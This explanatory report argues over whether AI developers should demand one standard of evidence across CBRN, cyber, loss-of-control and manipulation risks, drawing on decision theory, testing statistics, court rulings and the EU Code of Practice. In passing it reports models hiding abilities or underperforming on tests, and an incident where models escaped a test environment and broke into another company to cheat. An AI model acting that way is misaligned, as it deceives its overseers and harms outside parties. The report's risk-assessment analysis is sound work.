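# The institutional case for one standard of evidence across AI risk domains

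## How dangerous capabilities are judged, and why errors differ in cost

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, test each new one for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as guiding someone towards a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. If a model seems to have such an ability, the company adds safeguards, delays the release or limits who may use it. Developers and regulators judge each risk domain, or category of possible harm, separately, and a mistake may have far worse consequences in one domain than in another. The institutional case for one standard of evidence is the argument that they should still demand equally strong evidence in every domain, because of how varying standards affect regulators, auditors and the developers themselves.

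### From threat model to safeguards

Judging whether a capability is dangerous begins with a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a harm, by what route, and what stands in their way today. This rules out many impressive skills. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a capability as dangerous only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. He compares this to a ladder on which a novice, a criminal group and a state laboratory each start with some rungs in place (money, materials, trained people). A model may add others, and the danger depends on how many are still missing. For example, a model may be able to explain uranium enrichment, but it doesn't supply the centrifuges.

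From the threat model the developer derives a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it treats a model as dangerous and requires extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy under which the maker of ChatGPT does this, has two such levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. Critical lies above it and brings in safeguards while the model is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind both, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, so the company sets its own yardstick. (It may set a new one soon: OpenAI is rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

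Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines its thresholds by describing people and the tasks a system could help them do. One threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers systems that could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. The safeguards for this threshold include filters against dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security controls.

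*The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, an essay from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ranks arguments from first principles at the bottom, computer-based evaluations above them, and real-world uplift studies above those. Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other tools, and an uplift study measures it by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. Evaluations range from multiple-choice biology exams to long tasks in a simulated research environment. They supply most of the evidence because they cost less. SecureBio estimates that developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, while an uplift study large enough to trust costs millions. Evaluation scores usually understate what a model can do, because a motivated user with time may get more out of it than the testers did, and a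 model that recognises a test may hide its ability. Leaked answers in the training data, however, inflate scores.

Results from different levels of this hierarchy can disagree, as in two studies described in the CSIS guide. In one, nonexperts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with participants who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Neither study establishes whether a newer model that writes still better protocols crosses the threshold, so the developer has to decide how much evidence is enough.

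The baseline for comparison is also loosely defined. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers measure a model's added risk against human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or competitors' models, and a baseline that shifts with each release can hide a steady rise in absolute risk. The judgement is also made more than once. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes evaluating both the model and its safeguards during research, during use by its own staff and on release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

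### The four domains

Physical obstacles still provide much of the protection against biological weapons, because a model can supply expertise and troubleshoot a protocol but cannot provide materials or a laboratory. Anthropic sets one threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons and another for systems that could replace the few world-leading specialists able to develop new kinds.

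Cyber offence means breaking into computer systems. The whole operation takes place online, so a model with the right tools can carry out many or all of the steps itself.

Loss of control covers models that act against the intentions of the people who run them. Anthropic's threshold for this risk concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge. Such a system could, for instance, tamper with the training of its successors.

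Manipulation is the use of a model to change what people believe and do, against their interests and on a large scale. OpenAI's first framework defined a Critical level for it as content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI has since handled persuasion outside the framework, through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

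One event can belong to two risk domains. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get information that helped them cheat on the test. The incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false negative classes a dangerous model as safe, and a false positive does the reverse. The terms come from testing in general, where "positive" means that the thing sought is present. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, use cancer as an example. A missed tumour may delay treatment and lead to death, while a false alarm does much less harm.

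False alarms about AI models also do harm. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when OpenAI prepared its Astra model for release, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow, pause or stop it, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. This disruption is part of protecting people if the model is dangerous, but has no benefit if it is not. Defenders also lose out, because the skill that helps attackers find flaws also helps defenders find the ones they need to repair.

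The evidence is often inconclusive, and the outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof. A developer with a "ruling out" policy treats a model as dangerous until evidence shows that it is below the capability threshold, while a developer with a "ruling in" policy treats the model as safe until evidence shows that it has crossed it.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September after further evaluations, announced that OpenAI now believed Astra met the threshold. Meeting the threshold means that Astra, suitably equipped, could find unknown security holes and work out attacks on them, even against many strongly defended systems, without a human directing each step. The threshold stayed the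 same between the two announcements, but the evidence became stronger. A company that restricts whatever it cannot rule out would have acted on 7 August, while a company that waits until it believes the threshold has been met would have acted on 1 September.

A capability threshold fixes how much ability counts as dangerous, while an evidential standard fixes how strong the evidence must be before anyone accepts a claim about the model, such as the claim that it is below the threshold. Either can change without the other. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for automating AI research, and added a caveat about confidently ruling out that it had. Confidently ruling out that a model has crossed a threshold requires stronger evidence than judging that it has not, even though the threshold is the same.

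Developers sometimes write down their standard of evidence. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy let the company rule out a research threshold if a model had not reached an easier milestone on the way there, which left a safety margin. The current policy's recommendations for the whole industry call for "very high evidentiary standards" once AI systems do much of the risk analysis themselves and might manipulate the evidence. So a developer may want stronger evidence in one domain because the evidence there is easier to corrupt, regardless of how much harm an error would do.

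### The cost rule

The difference in cost between errors is still the most obvious reason to vary the standard of evidence, and decision theory gives an exact rule for doing so. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model is dangerous. Let C_FP and C_FN be the costs of a false positive and a false negative, with correct decisions costing nothing.

- Restricting the model is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP.
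- Leaving it unrestricted is a mistake only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost is *p* × C_FN.

Restriction is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of danger above which restricting the model has a lower expected loss than not restricting it. It differs in kind from a capability threshold, which is a level of ability.

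*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard machine learning reference for this rule. It shows that acting on the less likely possibility can be right, which surprises people. A bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate, and a developer may reasonably restrict a model that is probably safe.

Elkan also warned that the losses from both kinds of error must be measured from the same baseline. This matters for AI models because restricting a model sacrifices some legitimate use whether or not the model is dangerous. Suppose that this loss is B, and that an unrestricted dangerous model would do harm H, all of which the restriction would prevent. Then a false positive loses B and a false negative loses H − B, because leaving the model unrestricted preserves the legitimate use. With these values, the formula simplifies to *p*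 > B / H. If a false negative is 99 times as bad as a false positive, H is 100 times B.

The two costs affect the answer only through their ratio. The table applies three illustrative ratios, not measured in any domain, to a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous. It sets the cost of a false positive at one unit.

| C_FN : C_FP | Action threshold | Expected cost of restricting | Expected cost of not restricting |
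|---|---|---|---|
| 99:1 | 1% | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 3:1 | 25% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The same model, with the same evidence, would be restricted at 99:1 and released at the other two ratios. To clear a model, a developer needs evidence that brings the probability of danger below 1% at 99:1, but only below 50% at one of the other ratios.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much testing such ratios require. Kaur imagines a regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and who starts from even odds that the model is dangerous. The regulator tests the model with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and must tell a dangerous model from an acceptable one that gives such answers half as often. If the dangerous model gives a harmful answer once in 100 prompts, the regulator needs 915 prompts without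 one. The requirement rises to 9,204 prompts if the rate is once in 1,000, and to 92,097 if it is once in 10,000. By the same formula, a ratio of 3:1 requires only about 219 clean prompts at the once-in-100 rate, and a ratio of 1:1 requires none, because even odds are already the break-even point. These harm rates are assumptions, and Kaur notes that the true rates for chemical, biological and nuclear misuse are contested and largely unmeasured.

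Ling and Sheng point out that doubling the prior probability of danger has the same effect as doubling the cost of a false negative. Two domains with the same error costs can therefore share an action threshold but need different amounts of testing, because danger was more likely in one of them before testing.

This is awkward for advocates of one evidential standard for every domain, because few people think the cost ratio is the same everywhere. SecureBio, for example, considers a false negative in biology far worse than a false positive, though the evidence for other domains is more mixed. If the ratios differ, the rule gives a different action threshold for each domain, and using a single threshold raises the expected cost in some of them. With a 25% threshold everywhere, the model in the table would be released unrestricted in the 99:1 domain, at an expected cost of 9.9 instead of 0.9.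 With a 1% threshold everywhere, it would be restricted in the 1:1 domain, at an expected cost of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Any single threshold is wrong for at least two of the three ratios.

A case for one standard must therefore rest on something other than the expected loss from individual decisions. The proposed reasons are institutional: regulators can read results that follow one standard, developers cannot gain by moving a finding to a laxer category, auditors' conclusions become comparable, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already lists four large-scale risks together.

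## What "the same standard" can mean

A developer that promises to judge biology and manipulation by the same standard could be promising any of five things.

- The same burden of proof. The developer follows a "ruling out" policy in every domain, or a "ruling in" policy in every domain. One that mixes them has two burdens of proof, however carefully it tests.
- The same confidence. A claim that a model is below a capability threshold must reach the same level of certainty in each domain, such as 95%.
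- The same quality of evidence. Quality covers validity (the test measures the ability that matters), reproducibility (someone who repeats the test gets the same result) and elicitation (the testers tried equally hard to draw out everything the model can do).
- The same tolerated harm. The developer accepts the same expected harm in each domain, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.
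- The same procedure and form of report. Every domain goes through the same steps, and the results appear under the same headings.

A common procedure is the least demanding standard for developers, since two reports with identical headings can rest on evidence of very different strength. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a procedure that would fit any domain. Developers would publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify each one, and outside experts would review them. They also propose a single burden of proof, under which regulators would halt development if tests revealed danger or if a developer could not justify its assumptions.

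A standard can be uniform across domains without being uniform across companies, and vice versa. If a regulator required every developer to be 99% sure about biology and 80% sure about manipulation, the standard would be the same for every company but differ between domains. If one company required 95% in every domain and its competitor required 80%, each would be uniform across domains, but their standards would differ. Standards also change over time, as OpenAI's may when it finishes rewriting its framework. A company could raise its standard every year and remain uniform across domains, provided it raised the standard for all of them together.

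### Equal harm forbids equal confidence

Suppose a regulator tolerates 10 units of expected harm from any one domain, and a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm in biology and 100 in manipulation. (The figures are invented.) The regulator must then be 99% sure that the model is safe in biology but only 90% sure in manipulation, because a 1% chance of 1,000 units and a 10% chance of 100 units both come to 10. If it required 95% confidence in both, it would tolerate 50 units of expected harm in biology and 5 in manipulation. When the harms differ in size, a regulator can require equal confidence across domains or tolerate equal expected harm, but not both.

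The cost rule can be read in the same way. Its simplified form, *p* > B / H, is equivalent to *p* × H > B, so restriction is justified when the expected harm exceeds the value of the legitimate use it would prevent. Where B is the same in every domain, the rule sets a uniform limit on expected harm. Someone who wants stricter proof in biology because errors do more harm there may therefore also be defending one standard, applied to expected harm. The institutional reasons for uniformity mostly concern confidence, burden of proof and procedure, and the cost rule gives no reason to equalise these.

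### What a clean test rules out

Claims that a model is below a threshold are negative, and negative claims are harder to support than positive ones. If a model finds a certain kind of security hole once, the testers know that it can. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such successes as a lower bound on what the system can do, and says that nobody can be certain how much more it can do.

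Statistics can still say something about repeated failure. Suppose that testers would consider a model dangerous if it succeeded in at least 5% of its attempts at some task. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A dangerous model with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row. To rule out a 5% rate at 95% confidence, testers need enough attempts that a model with that rate would fail them all no more than 5% of the time. This takes at least 59 attempts, the smallest *n* for which (0.95)^*n* ≤ 0.05. Ruling out a 1% rate takes 299.

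| Success rate to rule out | Clean trials at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more trials, while lowering the rate from 5% to 1% requires five times as many. Two domains could therefore both have a "95% standard" while one requires five times as much testing, because its testers have to rule out a 1% rate rather than a 5% rate.

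These counts assume that every trial fails. If one succeeds, testers need 93 trials instead of 59 to rule out a 5% rate. Even a safe model with a true rate of 2.5%, half the limit, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 59 trials without a success, so testers who want to clear such models have to run more trials.

The same statistical confidence leaves more doubt in a domain where danger was more likely to begin with. Suppose a dangerous model succeeds in exactly 5% of attempts and a safe one never does. After 59 failures and no successes, which is enough for 95% confidence, the probability of danger is about 5% if it was 50% before the test, but about 30% if it was 90% before. So 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability that the model is safe.

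Published claims often fall short of even the minimum. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give the general form of this calculation, a one-sided test of whether a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. When they applied it to published data, they found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability were underpowered for the policy claims that accompanied them. Twenty trials without a success rule out only success rates above about 14%.

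Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also suggest sequential testing, in which testers check the evidence as it comes in and stop as soon as it is strong enough. This takes up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

"The same confidence" is also ambiguous when testers examine several capabilities at once. If a model sits exactly at the danger level in four domains and testers examine each one separately at 95% confidence, they have about a 19% chance of wrongly clearing it in at least one. The Bonferroni correction, one of the two that the paper covers, divides the permitted error among the tests, so each could be wrong only 1.25% of the time. Ruling out a 5% rate would then take 86 clean trials per domain instead of 59. A regulator who asks for 95% confidence has to specify whether it applies to each domain or to all of them together.

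### Equal confidence, unequal effort

In cyber offence a trial can be an automated run, and 299 of them may cost little once the test exists. In biology a trial may be a person in a laboratory, following the model's advice with real equipment. Ruling out a 1% success rate would take 299 people who used the model and all failed, and measuring uplift would require a comparison group as well. The laboratory trial with 153 participants could not have ruled out a 1% rate even if every one of them had used the model without success. (It was designed to compare two groups, which is a different question.)

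Testing is limited by time as well as money. SecureBio expects that researchers might repeat a proper uplift study once a year, but not for every new model. It also warns that a badly designed study may lead people to conclude there is no risk when the study could not detect it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, notes that even ordinary evaluations can't run constantly.

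SecureBio proposes using a few uplift studies to calibrate cheap tests. If researchers record where a model misled the participants, they can check whether automated tests of the same laboratory methods reveal the same weakness, and then run those tests on each new model. This would make equal confidence affordable in biology, but that confidence would depend on the link between test results and laboratory results, which SecureBio admits is currently poorly understood.

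That link depends on the quality of the evidence, and running more trials can't establish it. In an example from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, testers can't watch an amateur build a biological weapon, so they might test whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen. A large enough sample would give them 95% confidence about whether the model helps on the exam. They would still have to judge whether that result carries over to the laboratory, since a score on one set of questions predicts scores only on similar questions.

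A safety margin covers part of the gap. *Safety Cases* (2024), which studies how developers could justify that a system is safe, uses GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, as its example. GPT-2 is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but it is hard to rule out that better tools added after release would make an apparently harmless system dangerous. The developer must therefore show that the model falls well short of the threshold. The margin needed depends on how much those tools could add, and there is no reason to expect the same margin in every domain.

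Barnett and Thiergart examine how well developers can justify three assumptions: that they have thought of every route to harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the real harm, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. They consider all three potentially justifiable for misuse by people. Evaluators with enough expertise can try to find every route that an attacker would find, and they can give themselves an advantage by testing a version of the model without its safety training while the public gets only monitored access. These methods work less well for models that act on their own. Such a model may notice routes that no human would, cause harm without the skills that the test measures, or deliberately underperform. Barnett and Thiergart give reasons for these concerns but don't measure how often the assumptions fail.

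If they are right and the burden of proof lies with the developer, a single bar for evidence quality that is high enough to be useful in biology would block every model on loss of control, whatever its test results, until methods improve. Barnett and Thiergart accept that outcome. Lowering the bar enough for models to pass on loss of control would let weak evidence through in biology.

Reproducibility is a particular difficulty in biology. SecureBio points out that the most valid tests follow a specific route to harm so closely that publishing them could be dangerous, but keeping them private prevents outsiders from checking them. Developers can share the tests with auditors, but this only partly solves the problem.

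### One standard of proof in court, or several

Judges have argued for decades over whether a grave allegation needs stronger proof than a minor one. In most civil cases a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Courts call this the balance of probabilities or, in the United States, the preponderance of the evidence.

The US Supreme Court decided in 1979 that the standard of proof should vary between kinds of cases. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely, and the state's highest court thought a preponderance of the evidence was enough. In *Addington v. Texas*, Chief Justice Warren Burger (1979) explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. They share it about equally in a dispute over money, but in a criminal trial the state bears almost all of it because it must prove guilt beyond a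 reasonable doubt. Burger concluded that Addington should not have to bear an equal share because he could lose his liberty and be stigmatized.

This is close to the cost rule, but Burger did not adopt the criminal standard. He reasoned that doctors and relatives go on observing a committed patient and can correct a mistake, while a wrongly released patient goes without treatment. He also doubted that the state could ever meet the criminal standard. A criminal court asks whether the accused committed a particular act, whereas a commitment hearing asks whether someone is ill and likely to be dangerous, and psychiatrists can seldom be certain of that. The Court chose an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence.

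So the seriousness of the stakes justified a higher standard, but the limits of what anyone could prove kept it from being higher still. By the same reasoning, loss of control of AI could have a lower standard than biology even if the harms were equally great, because the evidence is harder to obtain.

*Addington* set a minimum standard of proof and left states free to demand more, so it did not make the standard uniform across states either. In a later case about people acquitted by reason of insanity, the US Supreme Court allowed commitment on a preponderance of the evidence, because there was less risk of committing someone for behaviour that was only odd. When the standard depends on the kind of case, a state could try to lower it by relabelling the case. The Court had earlier refused to let states avoid the criminal standard by calling juvenile proceedings civil.

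According to *Only One Civil Standard of Proof* (2008), a commentary on the Canadian case, British and Canadian courts had also tended to require a higher probability, or clearer evidence and closer scrutiny, when an allegation was serious. Both countries' highest courts ended this practice in 2008.

In the British case, *Re B*, a local authority wanted to take children into care, but the judge could not decide whether the alleged abuse had happened. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a real possibility of abuse was not enough. Baroness Hale said the standard was the balance of probabilities, "neither more nor less" (Family Law, *standard of proof in care proceedings is balance of probabilities*, 2008). She saw "no logical or necessary connection between seriousness and probability" (quoted in the digest *In re B (Children) (Care Proceedings)*, 2008). Lord Hoffmann added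 that for a court a fact either happened or did not. If the judge is left in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008) followed within four months. F.H. alleged that Ian McDougall, a supervisor at his residential school, had sexually assaulted him in the 1960s. The trial judge believed him. An appeal court overturned her finding because she had not applied a standard "commensurate with the allegation", and the Supreme Court restored it.

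*Standard of Proof in Civil Litigation*, by the law professor Jason Neyers (2008), reproduces Justice Rothstein's reasons at length, and they were mainly practical. Rothstein argued that decision-makers can understand "more likely than not", but that a requirement of 60% or 70% means little to them. He also thought it would be odd for a judge to find that something probably happened and then rule that it didn't. He objected to closer scrutiny in serious cases because it implies carelessness in the others. In *Addington*, Burger had also conceded that nobody had studied how well jurors understood the three American standards, and that they probably understood the intermediate one least. He kept that standard partly for its symbolic value.

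The two decisions did not make the law uniform across countries. *Our ethos is different from yours* (2008), a post on a New Zealand law blog, notes that New Zealand's highest court had kept a flexible standard that same year. The decisions also left the criminal standard in place, so both legal systems still have two standards, one for civil proceedings and one for criminal proceedings.

### What stays flexible under a single standard

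A court that applies one civil standard of proof still considers how likely an event was in the first place. Baroness Hale's example was an animal seen in Regent's Park, where London's zoo is. An animal on a lawn where people walk their dogs is more likely to be a dog than a lion, but one next to an open lions' enclosure may well be a lion. A witness who reports a lion on the lawn needs stronger support, though the standard is the same. Likewise, a single standard for AI models allows the probability of danger before testing to differ between domains.

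British judges also kept some freedom in how they examine the evidence. According to the summary in LCCSA's *In the Matter of D* (2008), the Lords called the civil standard "finite and unvarying" in a case decided on the same day as *Re B*, but accepted that some contexts call for a more critical or more anxious look at the facts. Rothstein allowed less of this freedom, since he wanted equal care in every case.

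Courts have the most flexibility in deciding what to do with the facts once they have found them. In *Re S-B (Children) (Care Proceedings)*, the UK Supreme Court confirmed in 2009 that past events must be proved on the balance of probabilities. For future harm, however, the likelihood that justifies protecting a child depends on how grave the harm would be, so a small chance that a parent will kill the child justifies immediate action, while a similar chance that the child will miss school does not.

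Developers could copy this arrangement by applying one standard of evidence in every domain to factual findings, such as whether a model completed a task and how often, while requiring safeguards at a lower probability of harm in biology than in manipulation. The findings would then be comparable, and the decisions could still follow the cost rule. But "this model has a dangerous capability" is partly a finding of fact and partly a prediction about what people could do with the model outside the test, so developers and regulators would have to agree on which parts of such a claim count as fact.

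The courts' example supports a uniform standard in AI less than it first appears to, because the standard they made uniform was undemanding. "More likely than not" is the 1:1 case of the cost rule, which suits disputes where either error is about equally bad. Few people would clear a model in biology because it was probably safe. A common standard for AI would have to be something like 95% or 99%, and it would face Rothstein's complaint that people cannot tell such figures apart. Testers can answer that complaint when they can count trials, since 59 and 90 clean runs are plainly different amounts of evidence. They cannot answer it when the question is whether they thought of every route to harm, because nothing countable separates an expert who is 99% sure of that from one who is 95% sure.

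## The EU Code of Practice: four risks under one procedure

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale risks specific to such models. A code of practice gives them a detailed way to do this. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics and civil society groups. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for dangerous capabilities.

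Signing the Code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, and others must show it some other way. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission's page on the Code, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Any uniformity in that chapter therefore applies to most leading Western developers, but not all.

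### What all four risks go through

Every signatory with a model in this class must assess four "specified" systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN): the model makes attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials easier or worse.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
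- Harmful manipulation: the model strategically distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights, and assess any they find.

The assessment follows the same steps for each risk. The signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could occur. It gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records and expert interviews, and then tests the model. It works out the routes to harm, estimates the probability and severity, and compares the result with acceptance criteria in its own safety framework. The signatory may proceed if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the steps.

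Appendix 3 of the chapter requires tests to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which covers internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the results are accurate within the test, which signatories can show through large enough samples, adequate statistical power and proof that the answers did not leak into the training data. External validity means that the results are a fair proxy for what the model does outside the test. Testers must also use state-of-the-art techniques to draw out the model's full ability, and must be at least as good at this as the people who would misuse the model in the scenario.

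These rules cover almost everything discussed as quality of evidence in the previous section, and their wording is the same for biology and manipulation. They also ease SecureBio's worry that the most valid biology tests are too dangerous to publish, because a signatory can support a claim of reproducibility by giving its test materials securely to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

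Signatories must give their testing teams enough time, and the chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example that suits most risks and methods. That may be plenty for automated cyber tests but is short for a laboratory study with human participants. Adequately qualified outside evaluators must also test the model for each risk. If a signatory searches early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may proceed without them. It must then count their absence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

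Measure 4.1 contains the strictest rule common to the four risks. For each one, a signatory must define tiers, which are close to what this report calls capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, be based on the model's capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not reached. A signatory may use different criteria for other systemic risks if tiers don't suit them, but not for these four. A company that finds manipulation hard to measure must therefore still define a measurable tier for it.

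The requirement to define a tier that has not been reached could soon matter in cyber offence. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical, and the company's Astra model has reached Critical. If OpenAI uses these levels as its tiers under the Code, it needs a third.

### What may differ between risks

Signatories must also leave a safety margin below the point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for model improvements after the assessment, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that fail.

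Suppose a signatory sets a tier at 60% success on a set of tasks in each of two domains (the figures are invented). In cyber offence, experience suggests that outsiders rarely get much more out of a model than the testers did, so the signatory subtracts 10 points and treats a model that scores 50% as having reached the tier. In biology, nobody knows how much more a patient user could get, so it subtracts 30 points and does the same at 30%.

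The signatory's two margins could come from a single standard, even though the one for biology looks stricter. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a tester who wants 95% confidence that the true ability lies below the tier needs a margin of about 1.645 standard deviations. That is about 10 points if the standard deviation is 6 points, and about 30 if it is 18. Different margins may therefore reflect different uncertainty at the same level of confidence, or a decision to require more confidence where errors would do more harm, and the wording of Measure 4.1 allows both.

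Under recital (c), one of the interpretive statements at the start of the chapter, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so if two harms are equally probable, the more severe one gets more scrutiny. This resembles the cost rule, but the recital is mainly about effort, particularly how detailed documents and reports should be. A company could write 200 pages on biology and 20 on manipulation and still require the same confidence in both.

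Signatories may express their risk estimates in different forms, such as a single word like "moderate", a pair of labels for probability and impact, or a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. The chapter's glossary also notes that the way to demonstrate internal and external validity "will differ for different systemic risks and model evaluation methods". For instance, a company could document how a simulated network differs from a real one, while a persuasion study would need other evidence. The glossary mentions sample size and statistical power but sets no minimum for either. A signatory may therefore base its claim on 20 trials with no successes, which rule out only success rates above about 14%, if it can defend that number of trials as large enough.

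Recital (a) comes closest in the chapter to specifying how strong the evidence for a safety claim must be. It says that signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. This standard is the same for all four risks, and the developer of a very weak model might meet it for each of them. But it applies only to the choice of methods. A signatory that uses state-of-the-art methods must find the risk acceptable, but does not have to rule it out conclusively.

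Recital (g) invokes the precautionary principle, especially for risks where the data do not yet permit a complete assessment. Under the recital, signatories should also consider current trends in adoption and research when they identify risks. A signatory following it would treat the difficulty of proving a risk as a reason for caution, whereas in *Addington* the difficulty of proof was a reason to require less of it.

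The work required for each risk can also differ when a model resembles an earlier one. A signatory can skip some of the work for a given risk, including the outside evaluation, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the signatory must foresee no materially different scenario. Signatories make this comparison separately for each risk, so a model that has improved at hacking but not at biology could need a full evaluation for cyber offence and a lighter one for CBRN.

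The reference model must normally have passed the full process. But a model already on the market before the chapter's publication qualifies without having done so, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. For these older models, the developer in effect follows a "ruling in" policy.

### How six risks became four

The first draft, circulated by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, who chaired the drafting groups, was open for comment until 28 November 2024. It named six risks: cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control, the automated use of models for AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), open for comment until 30 March 2025, listed only the present four, with a second list of further risks that signatories might consider.

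Both of the missing risks remain in some form. The final definition of loss of control includes models that autonomously create or improve AI systems, which covers much of the concern about automated research. Non-discrimination is now one of many examples that signatories draw on when they look for additional risks.

The chapter's criteria suggest why the drafters dropped discrimination. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can also discriminate, for example when they sort job applications. The drafters also followed "international approaches", a phrase from recital 110 of the Act, but this explains less because the same recital mentions harmful bias and discrimination alongside weapons and cyber offence.

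Companies gained more discretion over the same period. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, describes the third draft as a move from prescriptive rules to results, with the key performance indicators removed and the provisions on outside evaluation narrowed. Such indicators might have given the AI Office a common measure for the four risks, but the final text leaves each signatory to develop its own.

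### From one list to one standard of proof

The argument that the Code supports a uniform standard has three premises.

1. The four risks have the same status in the chapter.
2. Signatories put all four through the same assessment.
3. Risks with the same status and the same assessment must meet the same standard of proof.

The first premise is true, but the status is modest. The list exists "for the purpose of systemic risk identification", so a signatory cannot leave out any of the four risks, and Measure 4.1 adds the duty to define tiers. The list neither ranks the risks nor treats them as equally grave. The drafters expected systemic risks to differ in ways that affect how harmful an error would be. In an earlier part of the same appendix, signatories are asked to consider whether a risk develops quickly, sets off other risks or cannot be reversed.

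How far the second premise holds depends on which of the five meanings of "the same standard" is at issue.

| What could be uniform | What signatories must do | Same for all four risks? |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Show that a risk is acceptable before proceeding | Yes, apart from the allowance for older reference models |
| Confidence | Add an "appropriate" safety margin; no figure given | Left to each signatory |
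| Quality of evidence | Meet the rigour and elicitation rules | Same rules, but different ways of meeting them |
| Tolerated harm | Define what is "acceptable" and justify it | Left to each signatory |
| Procedure and report | Follow the same steps and report under the same headings | Yes, apart from exemptions risk by risk |

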